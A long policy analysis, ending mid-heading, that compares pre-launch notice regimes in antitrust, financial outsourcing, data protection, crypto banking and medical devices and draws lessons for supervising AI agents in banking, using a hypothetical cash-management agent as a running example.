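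The FTC and the Justice Department had used much the same form for nearly 50 years when they decided that it gave them too little information. A new version, which took effect on 10 February 2025, required companies to say more about the deal, their ownership and the markets in which they competed. The average time to complete a filing rose from 37 hours to 105, and Thompson Hine's *Antitrust MonTHly February 2026* (2026) advised companies to plan for the higher figure.

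Companies seem to have hurried to file before the change. They reported 213 deals in February 2025 and 75 in March, compared with 139 and 123 in the same months of 2024.

The FTC argued that 30 days is a short time to spot a harmful merger, and that officials need good information at the start. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who opposed the first draft, voted for a slimmer final version and defended it after becoming chairman. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued in January 2025, arguing that the FTC had exceeded its powers and not justified the burden.

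At 68 extra hours for each of the 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025, companies would spend 262,000 more hours a year, or about 6,400 for every second request the agencies issued. Most of that time would go into describing deals that gave no cause for concern.

A federal court in Texas struck down the form on 12 February 2026. The law allows the FTC to ask for what is "necessary and appropriate", and the judge took this to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the court noted that about 92% of past filings had led to no investigation, and quoted the FTC's own statement that the existing system "has been a success". Milbank (2026), another law firm, reported that the court also faulted the FTC's reasons for rejecting alternatives.

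On appeal, the FTC said that the judge had wrongly demanded an example of a harmful merger that the new form would have caught, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The complaint is fair because a merger that officials missed is hard to produce as evidence, but such mergers can be studied. Brand and colleagues found that, among reported hospital mergers without a second request, prices rose more when officials had ended the wait early than when they had used the full 30 days. Officials had evidently cleared some mergers that needed a longer review. The finding doesn't show whether a longer form would have changed their decisions.

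According to Wollmann's website, the FTC had also cited his finding that enforcement falls by about 90% when companies do not have to notify. This is strong evidence for requiring a notice but no evidence for requiring a longer one, because he compared reported deals with unreported ones. He has also suggested a simpler form for small deals.

An appeals court refused in March 2026 to keep the new form in force during the appeal, and the old one returned. The FTC then asked the public how to improve the form, and in May it had the appeal put on hold while it considered a revision. It aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update* (2026). Officials can still ask companies for the same information informally during the first 30 days, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* notes. This may be a decent compromise, because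 officials put the extra questions only to companies whose first answers worry them.

A financial supervisor designing a notice for AI agents would also be tempted to ask every firm for all the information that might be useful about a few. It would be in a better position than the FTC if it could name a decision that each answer might change.

### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Mergers justify a long wait because they are hard to undo once staff have moved, factories have closed, and each company has learned the other's secrets. Before 1976, some companies merged quickly and quietly, then dragged out the lawsuits. The government's challenge to one gas company's purchase of a potential competitor lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

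A bank can switch off its cash agent in seconds, which weakens the case for a 30-day standstill but doesn't eliminate it. Switching the agent off doesn't reverse transfers it has already made, and the bank may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster.

A merger also happens only once, so Edwards would have had nothing further to notify if it had been allowed to buy JenaValve. The cash agent will keep changing after launch. If each model update required a new 30-day wait, six updates a year would mean 180 days of waiting.

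Officials also know much more in advance about a merger than about an AI agent. They can see which products overlap, who the other competitors are and what the executives wrote about them. An agent's most important mistakes may appear only when it handles real customers' accounts, for example when a salary arrives late or a landlord changes the date rent is due. A supervisor might learn less from thirty days of reading the bank's description of the agent than from one week's results from the first thousand accounts.

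## What do outsourcing notices show about the companies behind a firm's systems?

Outsourcing notices show which companies a financial firm relies on, what it uses them for and how hard they would be to replace. A supervisor that collects notices from every bank can also find out whether many banks depend on the same supplier. The notices contain much less about what a supplier's software does. For example, a supervisor may learn that a bank rents an AI model from a company without learning that the model can move customers' money.

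### Why supervisors ask about suppliers

A firm remains responsible for work it outsources, just as it is for a trading algorithm it buys. APRA's *CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), a standard from Australia's banking and insurance supervisor, lets a firm rely on a supplier only if the firm can still meet its own obligations in full. Under an EU standard reproduced by the software company GraceGRC, a firm's managers also remain responsible when a supplier subcontracts work.

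Supervisors also want to find the suppliers that many firms share. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires firms to assess concentration risk before they sign a technology contract, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. But a bank can count only its own contracts, not the ones other firms have with the same supplier.

A few companies supply many of the AI models that firms use. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2024 survey, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73%. In October 2025 the FSB said dependence on outside suppliers was among the AI risks that are particularly hard to monitor, because data are limited and the systems are opaque and keep changing.

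### Before the contract or after it

Supervisors disagree about whether they need to hear of a contract before the firm signs it.

| Rule | When the firm gives notice | Before or after the contract |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA, Article 28(3) | "In a timely manner", while the contract is still planned | Before |
| Luxembourg: DORA notice | At least three months before the planned start, or one month with certain local suppliers | Before |
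| UK: current guidance on material outsourcing | When the firm intends to enter the arrangement | Before |
| UK: rule from 18 March 2027 | When entering or significantly changing a material arrangement, and ideally before any commitment | Before |
| Australia: service needed for a critical operation | Within 20 business days after signing or materially changing the agreement | After |
| Australia: material service performed abroad | Before entering the arrangement, with no fixed period | Before |
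| US: Bank Service Company Act | Within 30 days after the contract or the start of the service, whichever comes first | After |

DORA's duty covers technology services that support a "critical or important" function, one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance. A firm must also tell its supervisor when an existing function becomes critical, under Article 28(3) (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). The article sets no deadline in days, and national supervisors handle notices differently. Spain's securities supervisor, the CNMV, has firms email its cybersecurity mailbox. In February 2026 someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, whether to send a complete new register or only the changed rows. EIOPA rejected the question, according to its *3506* (2026).

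Luxembourg has the clearest deadline. CSSF's *Definition of “ICT services” under DORA* (2025), a notice from the country's financial supervisor, requires firms to file as early as possible and at least three months before the planned start of the arrangement. The period falls to one month if the supplier is a "support PFS", a local company that the CSSF already licenses to serve financial firms. (The three months run to the start of the service, although EY's *How investment fund managers can seamlessly align digital resilience with delegation oversight* counts them back from the contract.)

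The shorter period makes sense because officials already know the supplier. Supervisors of AI agents could likewise ask for less notice when a bank uses a model company they have already examined. But three months is a long time for an AI product. The bank might file in January with test results for one version of a model and launch in April with another.

In Britain, the FCA's *Notification of Third Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026) will require a firm to notify the regulator when it enters or significantly changes a material arrangement with a supplier. The FCA will still expect notice before the firm makes any commitment, but the firm may go ahead without waiting for a reply. The FCA deliberately set no deadlines for filing or for its own review, and stressed that the process is not an approval.

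In Australia, the deadline for notifying APRA depends on where the supplier does the work, not where it has its headquarters. An Australian bank that relies on an American company's model for a critical operation has up to four weeks after signing to report the contract if the model runs on servers in Sydney, but must notify APRA before signing if it runs in Oregon.

Since 1978, American banks have had to notify their supervisor after signing an outsourcing contract. Before then, a bank had to meet a condition before it could outsource such services, according to the notes to the statute on govinfo. Notice after signing is enough for mapping which banks depend on which suppliers, but by then the bank has less power to demand changes from the supplier. American and Australian supervisors have other powers that partly make up for this. US agencies may examine the supplier's work as if the bank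 did it on its own premises, according to the text of the Act on govinfo. In Australia, APRA can require a bank to change an arrangement if it has concerns, and the bank's contract must let APRA see the supplier's records and visit its premises.

### What firms have to report

In the American notice, a firm only has to report that the relationship exists. The British form has 53 fields. They cover the supplier's name and identification code, the type of service, where the supplier stores data, the yearly cost, the latest audit and risk assessment, and how easily the firm could replace the supplier. The firm must also say whether a senior manager has signed off on the contract.

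From 2027, firms will also send the FCA an annual register of all their material arrangements. British branches of foreign firms will have to file the register but not the notices, so a branch could sign a contract just after one year's reporting date and not report it for more than a year.

The FCA estimated that the third-party rules would cost firms £6.5 million to £14.1 million at the start, and then a total of £40,000 to £120,000 a year. Some firms expected higher costs but did not offer other figures. The yearly estimate looks low. If 500 firms had to report, even the upper figure would allow each only £240 a year, barely enough to pay a compliance officer for an afternoon. The FCA plans to check after two years whether the data have helped it spot firms' dependence on the same suppliers in time.

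DORA's register is broader because it covers all of a firm's technology contracts, not only those for critical functions. The firm reports on its contracts every year and must show its supervisor the full register on request. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, treats this reporting as separate from the notice of planned contracts.

The register also covers suppliers' subcontractors. Templates in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) rank a firm's direct supplier as 1, that company's subcontractor as 2, and so on. For critical services, the firm must list the subcontractors whose failure would impair security or continuity. It must also rate the supplier from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable", say whether it has an exit plan, and give the date of the last audit, or 31 December 9999 if there was none.

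Firms told the FCA that they struggle to get information about companies beyond their direct suppliers. The FCA still kept the ranking because it wants to find the points on which many services depend. It asks firms to report only the most critical parts of the supply chain.

### From a poor trial to a list of 19 companies

The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, tested the DORA registers in 2024, before firms had to file them. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, according to the accounting firm EY. Half of the rest failed no more than five.

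Firms in the trial reported over 25,000 contracts with roughly 10,000 suppliers. They also reported more than 18,000 functions and rated 80% of them critical. Most of the registers were incomplete, and EY suspected that firms had started with their most important functions and left out the others. If firms kept rating so many functions critical, the rating would hardly help a supervisor decide which notices to read first.

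Firms filed the first full registers in the spring of 2025, and the European authorities used them to decide which suppliers were critical to European finance as a whole. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) records that the authorities published a list of 19 companies on 18 November 2025. The authorities now oversee these companies directly and can request information, inspect them and make recommendations. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *DORA* (2025) describes the list as a mix of cloud companies, data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology.

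So the registers have already had a practical use, which the evidence does not show for most notices of algorithmic trading. But the authorities did not need very clean data to find these companies. Microsoft would still appear in thousands of contracts if a tenth of banks entered the wrong code for it. The same error rate could matter much more for a young AI company with forty bank customers, especially if the largest banks made the mistake.

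### Which of the critical suppliers provide AI models

Several of the ICT providers that EU regulators have designated as critical under DORA supply AI, including the three largest cloud companies. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, whose groups develop their own AI models and sell access to models made by others. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, as well as Oracle and SAP, which offer AI with their cloud services and business software. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, were not on the list.

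A bank can use an AI model through a provider that European officials have designated for direct oversight under DORA, even if they have not designated the model's developer. It might rent Anthropic's model from Amazon, for instance. The officials could then question Amazon about outages and security, but Amazon might know little about why the model misjudges a customer's bills. They would need to ask Anthropic about that, and DORA does not give them direct oversight of a developer they have not designated.

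Renting models through cloud companies also makes it harder to count who uses them. Suppose 22 banks in the EU build cash agents on the same developer's model. Ten rent it directly from the developer, seven rent it through a cloud company, and five buy a finished agent from a software firm. If officials search the DORA registers for the developer's identification code, they will find the ten that rent directly. They may miss the seven that use the cloud company, because it runs its own copy of the model and could keep running it for a while during an outage at the developer, so those banks may not list the developer. The five that buy a finished agent should list the developer as a subcontractor if they rate the service as critical, but they can do so only if the software firm tells them which model it uses. The search could therefore find from 10 to 22 banks.

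Officials could not search for AI contracts under DORA, because its templates list 19 types of technology service and none of them is AI. One bank might enter its agent as "data analysis" and another as "software-as-a-service". The British form is better here because firms can choose "artificial intelligence & machine learning" as a type of service. Officials could use that category to find British banks' AI contracts even when the banks named different suppliers, though the form has no field for the model itself.

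The question about replacing a supplier is also hard to answer when the supplier provides a model. A bank's engineers may be able to switch the cash agent to another developer's model in an afternoon, but the new model might estimate bills differently, so the bank would have to repeat its tests before trusting the agent with customers' rent money. A bank that considered only the engineering work would understate its dependence on the supplier.

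### When a rented model counts

Under DORA, a rented model almost certainly belongs in the register. The law covers ongoing digital and data services, whether or not they count as outsourcing. CMS's *EU’s final ITS version extends the scope of ICT services* notes that the definition is meant to be broad. The bank must give advance notice only if the model supports a critical or important function.

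British law currently gives more weight to whether an arrangement counts as "outsourcing", which normally means paying someone to do what the firm would otherwise do itself. A bank that buys a finished cash agent might be outsourcing, while one that rents a model and builds its own agent on top could argue that it has only bought a component. The FCA's *Material Third Party Reporting* (2026) supports that argument, since it gives AI models as an example of something a firm may acquire without outsourcing. From March 2027 the distinction will matter much less, because the new rule covers both kinds of arrangement if they are material.

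An arrangement is material if disruption or failure of the service could cause "intolerable levels of harm" to clients, threaten the financial system, or cast serious doubt on whether the firm can meet its obligations. The FCA normally expects AI models for trading to be material when they are key to an important service, while tools that monitor website traffic generally are not.

The cash agent falls between these examples. Few customers would notice if the model stopped working for an hour, but a two-day outage at the end of the month might leave thousands of people with their rent money stuck in a savings account. The bank would probably have to treat the contract as material, unless it had a simple program ready to move the money back.

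The FCA's form covers disruption quite well, with a question about how many hours of it the bank could tolerate before clients suffered too much harm. It has no similar question about a model that runs all month but sets aside too little for heating bills. The legal definition includes failures in performance as well as disruption, so a careful bank might report this danger in the optional comments on its risk assessment, but a bank could complete every required field without mentioning it.

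Banks can also download some models for free and run them on their own computers. Banks that download the same model share its faults, as they would if they rented it. But DORA's register would probably not include the model, because nobody is providing an ongoing service. The FCA mentions open source software as a possible third-party arrangement, but it is unclear whom the bank should name as the supplier, or what notice period it should enter when there is no contract.

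### When the supplier updates the model

Most of these rules depend on a contract, and a supplier can replace a model without changing the contract. The table shows how the rules would apply to four changes made after the cash agent's launch.

| What happens | EU: DORA | UK from March 2027 | Australia | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier moves customers' data to another country | No separate notice | Notice | Notice first, if the data leave Australia and the service is material | No new notice |
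| The supplier replaces the model | No separate notice | Only if it materially alters the risks | Only if the agreement materially changes | No new notice |
| The bank connects a model it already rents for office work to customers' accounts | Unclear | Probably | Only if the agreement materially changes | Probably not |
| Customers start using agents of their own | No | No | No | No |

The FCA comes closest to covering updates. It defines a significant change as one that materially alters the nature, scale or complexity of the risks, and a new model could do that. But its examples are about the scope of the service, data, the supplier's ownership or finances, and changes of supplier or key subcontractor. A bank that followed the examples would notify the FCA if its supplier moved stored data from London to Dublin, but might not if the supplier replaced the model that decides how much of a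 customer's salary to put into savings.

A bank cannot notify its supervisor of a model update it never hears about, but it could insist in its contract on advance warning and on the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. CPS 230 already requires Australian contracts to make suppliers disclose the other important companies they rely on, though it has no similar requirement for model changes.

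The bank can also change the risk on its own. Suppose it signed a contract in 2025 so that its staff could use a model to draft emails, and in 2027 it connects the same model to a million current accounts. DORA requires notice of a planned contract for a critical function, or of a function that becomes critical. Because the contract already exists and moving customers' deposits was already critical, the bank might, on a literal reading, be able to wait for the next yearly register, though a cautious bank would tell its supervisor anyway. In Britain, the bank would probably have to give notice because it had greatly expanded its use of the supplier's service.

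### Agents that customers bring themselves

Outsourcing rules do not cover an agent that works for the customer. The British definition requires an arrangement between the firm and someone who provides it with a product or service. If a customer gives a technology company's agent the password to their current account, the bank has no contract with that company and may not know it exists.

The FCA might hear about some of these agents from the companies that run them. A company that starts payments for customers through official connections to their banks normally needs authorisation as a payment institution. The 2027 rule covers authorised British payment institutions, so the company would have to tell the FCA about a model it rented if the arrangement was material. The company behind a general-purpose assistant that logs in through the customer's web browser may have no such authorisation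 and send no notices.

Suppose an update to that assistant makes it move too much money out of 6,000 current accounts at twelve banks. Each bank would see about 500 unusual transfers, all from customers who had apparently logged in correctly. The supervisor could search all twelve banks' registers and still not find the company that made the assistant.

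## How has notice before launch worked in data protection, banking and medicine?

Notice before launch has worked badly in data protection and banking. European data protection authorities collected more notices than they could use, and the EU abolished its general duty to notify in 2018. American bank regulators left firms waiting for an answer on crypto assets with no deadline, and withdrew their notice requirements in 2025. American rules for medical devices have lasted longer, but only after Congress turned a notice into something close to a licence. The device regulator can now let AI products change without a new filing each time.

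### Europe's register of data processing

A 1995 EU directive generally required organisations to notify a national authority before they processed personal data by computer. The notice listed the organisation's name, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU and an outline of security measures. Most of this went into a public register. Organisations could usually start once they had filed, although authorities were supposed to check especially risky processing first.

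The duty to notify applied very broadly, since almost every organisation keeps personal data on a computer. Countries could exempt low-risk processing, but they did so in different ways, so a company working in ten countries might face ten sets of rules. Britain's register listed several hundred thousand organisations by 2012, while the authority that kept it had a few hundred staff. Many entries used standard phrases such as "staff administration" or "accounts and records", so an official reading them would have learned little that wasn't already obvious.

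The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, abolished the general duty to notify. Lawmakers explained in a recital, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 89 Elimination of the general reporting requirement*, that notification created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". They wanted authorities and organisations to focus on processing likely to pose a high risk, for example because it used new technology.

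The European Commission estimated in 2012 that notifications cost businesses €130 million a year, which abolition would save, but the rules replacing them had costs too. The British government expected the Commission's draft to cost the UK between £100 million and £360 million a year, including about £80 million for impact assessments, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012). At the exchange rate of the time, £80 million was about €100 million, so assessments in the UK alone would have cost about three-quarters of what the whole EU saved on notifications. The British government opposed the draft and had reason to stress its costs, and the two estimates used different methods. Still, they suggest that the case for abolition was more about where organisations should spend their effort than about saving money.

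Abolishing the notice requirement also affected the authorities. An official opinion on the impact assessment, published by the European Commission (2012), called for a better account of what the change would mean for them. In Britain, notice fees paid for the authority's data protection work. Britain later dropped the requirement but kept a yearly fee.

### What replaced the notices

Under the GDPR, most organisations must keep an internal record of how they process personal data, which the authority can ask to see. Before processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, an organisation must also write an impact assessment that describes the processing, the risks and the measures it will take against them, but it does not normally send this to anyone.

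The exception is Article 36, on prior consultation. An organisation must consult the authority before it starts processing if the assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. It may pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its ordinary powers, which include banning the processing. If it does not reply by the deadline, it can still intervene later.

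Authorities publish little about how often organisations use Article 36, and there seems to be no reliable EU-wide count. It is probably rare, given the incentives. Britain has kept much the same rules, and the bank with the cash agent shows how they might work. Its staff would probably have to write an assessment, because the agent analyses the spending of a million people and acts on the results. They might at first rate the risk as high. They could then add a cap on transfers and a button that lets customers switch the agent off, decide that the remaining risk was moderate, and keep the assessment on file without telling the authority. That would be a good outcome if the bank had judged the risk correctly, since the assessment would have improved the agent without taking up an official's time. But nobody outside the bank would be in a position to notice a mistake.

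So Europe went from a duty that covered nearly everyone to one that firms can usually avoid by their own assessment. When American companies stopped having to report small mergers, investigations of those mergers almost disappeared. It is hard to tell whether Europe's change similarly weakened data protection, because the GDPR also brought much larger fines and a duty to report data breaches.

The main lesson of the old register is that a duty to notify can produce notices that nobody reads. The duty applied equally to a dentist's appointment book and a database of people's debts, and the entries used standard phrases that gave officials no reason to look at one before another. A duty to notify supervisors of every use of AI in a bank would probably fail for the same reasons, however many officials the supervisor assigned to read the notices.

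### Three letters about crypto

American bank regulators started with far fewer notices. Between November 2021 and August 2022, three agencies told banks to contact them about crypto assets, which are digital assets, such as Bitcoin, that rely on cryptography. The agencies were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks; and the Federal Reserve, which supervises most of the others.

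| Agency | First letter | What it asked of banks | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | November 2021 | Give notice of certain activities, and wait for written non-objection | March 2025 |
| FDIC | April 2022 | Give notice of planned or current activities, and supply information | March 2025 |
| Federal Reserve | August 2022 | Give notice before starting (from August 2023, wait for non-objection to activities with dollar-linked tokens) | April 2025 |

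The OCC's rule was the strictest, but banks at least knew they needed an answer from the agency. The FDIC's letter looked milder because it did not require banks to wait for approval. The FDIC asked for enough information to judge the risks to the bank, its customers and the financial system, and promised "relevant supervisory feedback" in a timely manner.

In practice, some banks had to wait. The FDIC sent them "pause letters" asking them not to start or expand crypto activities while it reviewed those activities, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023). The letters went out between March 2022 and May 2023, so the first came before the general request for notices. The activities included holding crypto assets for customers, lending against them, and helping customers buy and sell them through another company.

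The inspector general found that the FDIC had set no deadline for answering these banks and had not defined what would end a review. By August 2023, at least three months after the last pause letters, some banks had received no feedback. The number is redacted in the public version of the evaluation. When one bank asked the FDIC to approve its plans, the FDIC replied that its procedure "does not provide for the issuance of an FDIC non-objection" and asked the bank not to proceed until it had feedback.

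The inspector general also found that the FDIC had identified many risks from crypto but had not worked out how likely or serious they were, so officials had no clear standard for deciding which plans were safe enough. The FDIC accepted both recommendations, which were to plan a proper risk assessment and to set a timeframe and a clear end for its reviews. It expected to finish by the end of January 2024.

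### Caution or an unspoken veto?

Supporters of the FDIC's approach can point to the crypto market, whose total value fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022, and customers then pulled billions of dollars out of Silvergate, a Californian bank that served crypto companies. Silvergate announced in March 2023 that it would close. As a deposit insurer, the FDIC had good reason to be careful about letting more banks into crypto during those months. It knew of 96 banks under its supervision that were involved in crypto or interested in it, and it sent pause letters to only 24.

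Critics see the letters as a veto that officials never had to defend. Grewal (2025), chief legal officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, told Congress that the letters were part of a "debanking trend" in which regulators cut a lawful industry off from banks. Coinbase had paid for the freedom-of-information lawsuit that made many of the letters public, and it stood to gain from easier access to banking.

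The day before that testimony, the FDIC (2025) released 790 pages, including 64 records of correspondence with the 24 banks that had received pause letters and 111 records about other institutions. Travis Hill, the agency's acting chairman, said that banks had almost always met resistance, including repeated requests for information and months of silence, and that the great majority had stopped trying. Hill had criticised the policy before taking charge, so his summary was not neutral, but it fits what the inspector general had found under the previous leadership.

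The evidence supports the critics' complaints about procedure more strongly than their claims about motive. The inspector general did not find that the FDIC had set out to block crypto, but warned that it might "inadvertently" hold back innovation. Whatever the officials intended, a bank that waited a year lost the business. A refusal with reasons would have been more useful, because the bank could then have changed its plans, disputed the reasons or perhaps gone to court.

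A bank also cannot treat its supervisor's request as mere advice, because the same officials examine the bank, rate its management and decide how strictly to treat its other problems. The parties to a merger may close their deal if antitrust officials stay silent for 30 days. The banks had no similar deadline after which they could proceed, and few would have launched a product after their supervisor had asked them in writing to pause.

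The agencies removed the notice requirements in 2025 instead of adding deadlines to them. The FDIC said banks could take part in permitted crypto activities without its prior approval if they managed the risks. Removing the requirements ended the delays, but the agencies gave up a routine early warning of which banks were entering the market.

Congress chose a different remedy that July, in a law on stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar). A company needs a licence to issue them, but the regulator must decide within 120 days of receiving a substantially complete application. If it misses the deadline, the application counts as approved. If it refuses, it must give written reasons. A bank applying for this licence therefore knows more about when it can start than a bank that only had to notify the FDIC in 2022.

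The lesson for AI agents is that if a supervisor doesn't respond to a notice, people should be able to rely on its silence. Suppose the bank files its notice for the cash agent and the supervisor replies, "Please hold off while we look into this." The supervisor may be right to worry, but it should have to state its concern and say when the pause will end. If it does neither, the pause should lapse.

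### A medical notice that became a clearance

Most new medical devices that need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach the market through a "premarket notification", usually called a 510(k) after a section of the law. In 1976 it was only a notice. Congress required full approval for just the riskiest devices. Makers of other devices had to tell the FDA at least 90 days before they began selling them, as the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) recounts.

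The maker had to show that its device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Otherwise, the device went into the group that needed full approval. Congress left the phrase undefined, and the FDA applied it generously, partly because it lacked the staff to review more devices in full. The FDA also accepted chains of comparison, so a new device could be equivalent to one from 1985, which was equivalent to one from 1980, which was equivalent to one from before the law. Each year between 1976 and 2009, the agency rejected the claim of equivalence for only 1–4% of the devices notified.

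At first, a manufacturer could sell a device if the FDA did not object within 90 days. Dickinson (1996), a reporter who covered the industry, recalled a device that went on sale on the 91st day, before the FDA sent its objection on the 96th. In 1990 Congress required manufacturers to wait for an FDA order allowing the sale, and it made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016. Device manufacturers had grown used to automatic entry, and many thought the new requirement was worse than the problem it was meant to fix.

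FDA's process for medical devices is still called premarket notification, but in the terms used for the other regimes it is a licence. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, a maker must file at least 90 days before it offers a device for sale, and may not sell it until it receives a letter finding the device substantially equivalent. The test is unusual because the maker has to show that its product is as safe and effective as an older one, which may never have had a thorough review itself.

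For that reason, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) treats it as misbranding for a maker to suggest that its device has official approval because it went through premarket notification. Banks might make similar claims about AI agents, for instance by advertising a savings agent as "registered with the regulator". A supervisor that only files notices away would need a rule against such claims.

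### How long clearance takes

Outright refusal is still rare. FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports what had happened by the end of June 2026 to the 3,867 notifications from fiscal 2025 that its device centre accepted for review.

| Outcome | Notifications |
|---|---|
| Cleared | 3,234 |
| Found not substantially equivalent | 143 |
| Withdrawn | 229 |
| Deleted from the queue | 157 |
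| Still awaiting a decision | 98 |

The FDA reports a clearance rate of 95.8%, but this counts only notifications that received a decision. If withdrawn and deleted notifications are included, about one in seven ended without clearance. Some makers whose notifications were withdrawn or deleted probably expected a refusal, while others may have run out of money or changed their plans.

The average decision took 141 days. The FDA had the file for about 76 of those days, and the makers spent the rest answering its questions. The FDA's 90-day target excludes the time makers spend preparing answers, so the agency met it in 98% of cases even though most makers waited longer than 90 days. A fifth of the decisions took about eight months or more.

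The FDA and the industry also set a joint goal for the total time, which was 124 days for fiscal 2024. The average that year was 139 days, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. MedTech Dive (2026), citing an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, reported that devices cleared in the first half of 2026 had taken about 156 days. The FDA had cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and was trying to hire over 2,000 people.

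A five-month wait is a bigger problem for software than for surgical clamps, since a maker may sell the same clamp for ten years. A maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and it must judge for itself whether a change meets that threshold. If an AI product needed a new clearance for each significant improvement, patients might spend much of the year using a version that the maker already knew how to improve. Worse, the maker might put off improvements to avoid the paperwork.

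### Agreeing changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress let device makers seek authorisation for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without another submission.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to list the specific changes they intend to make and set out a protocol for each. The protocol covers the data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, what test the new version must pass and how it will release the update. The FDA also asks makers to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

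Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The software was trained on images from two brands of scanner, and the company wants to add a third. Under its plan, the company might retrain the software on at least 5,000 images from the new scanner and test it on 1,000 others not used in training. The new version must find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in the test images and perform no worse than before on the two original brands. If it meets both requirements, the company can release it the same week. Otherwise, the company must keep the old version or go back to the FDA. A version that detected lung cancer would need a new submission however well it performed, because changes made under the plan must stay within the device's intended use.

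When another device is compared with this one, the law also requires the comparison to use the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. This guards against gradual drift, because a maker cannot make a series of small, unreviewed changes and then use the result as the standard for its next product.

Under these plans, the regulator does its work at the start, when it can still influence how the company will test. The plans also make it easier to tell later whether the company kept its word, because its test scores can be compared with the agreed threshold. They are the most useful idea in American device law for AI agents, because agents will change often and requiring a fresh notice for each change would soon recreate the register that nobody read.

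Agreeing on changes in advance has limits. The X-ray company controls its own training, while the bank with the cash agent may rent a model that its supplier changes without saying how. The bank could agree in advance on tests for a new version, but not on what the supplier will change. X-rays also have a fairly clear right answer, whereas the right amount to leave in a current account depends on bills that have not arrived yet. There is also little public evidence so far on how well AI devices perform after several rounds of planned changes.

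### Utah's acne prescriptions

Oversight can also change on a schedule agreed in advance. In a pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a doctor had originally chosen those treatments.

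That October, the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review described the conditions in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and doctors become less involved as the number of patients grows.

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards |
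| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The state approved the pilot, so this is an example of permission rather than notice. But a supervisor with the power to set conditions could attach similar stages to a notice. A bank might have a person approve every transfer for the first hundred customers, review transfers the next day for the following few thousand, and check samples after that. Officials would then learn how the agent behaves with real customers before it reached a million of them.

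The rarer a serious mistake is, the less likely the first stages are to reveal it. If the system made one with 1 patient in 20, doctors would almost certainly see several among the first 100 patients. If it made one with 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing any would be about 10% among the first 100 and about 39% among the first 500. (The chance of seeing none in n patients is 0.999 to the power n, if mistakes occur independently and doctors always recognise them.) Even if doctors saw no mistakes in 500 patients, the error rate could still be about 0.6%.

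That is probably good enough for acne creams, where a poor choice usually means sore skin or a few wasted weeks, but it would not be for blood thinners. An error rate of 0.6% in the cash agent would affect 6,000 customers in a million, so the early stages would need to be much larger. The mistakes also might not be independent. Observing a hundred customers who join in March would teach the bank little about what the agent does in December, when people spend more and some employers pay early.

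The published stages depend on how many patients the system has treated. A stricter schedule would also depend on results: the doctor's role would shrink only if few prescriptions needed correcting, and would grow again if corrections increased. The schedule would also have to cover model updates. If Nolla replaced the model after the 500th patient without restarting the count, doctors would check a weekly sample of the new model's prescriptions even though no doctor had approved its first hundred.

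## Which agent failures could a supervisor see before launch?

A supervisor that asked directly could learn before launch that many safeguards were missing, such as a limit on an agent's spending. It would seldom foresee the mistake that later made the safeguard necessary. Other dangers would show up only when a supervisor compared several firms' notices, and some only after agents began dealing with real customers and one another. The two accidents that officials have described in most detail involved ordinary trading software, but the officials' findings show what each firm lacked beforehand and who could have known.

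### Knight Capital's forgotten code

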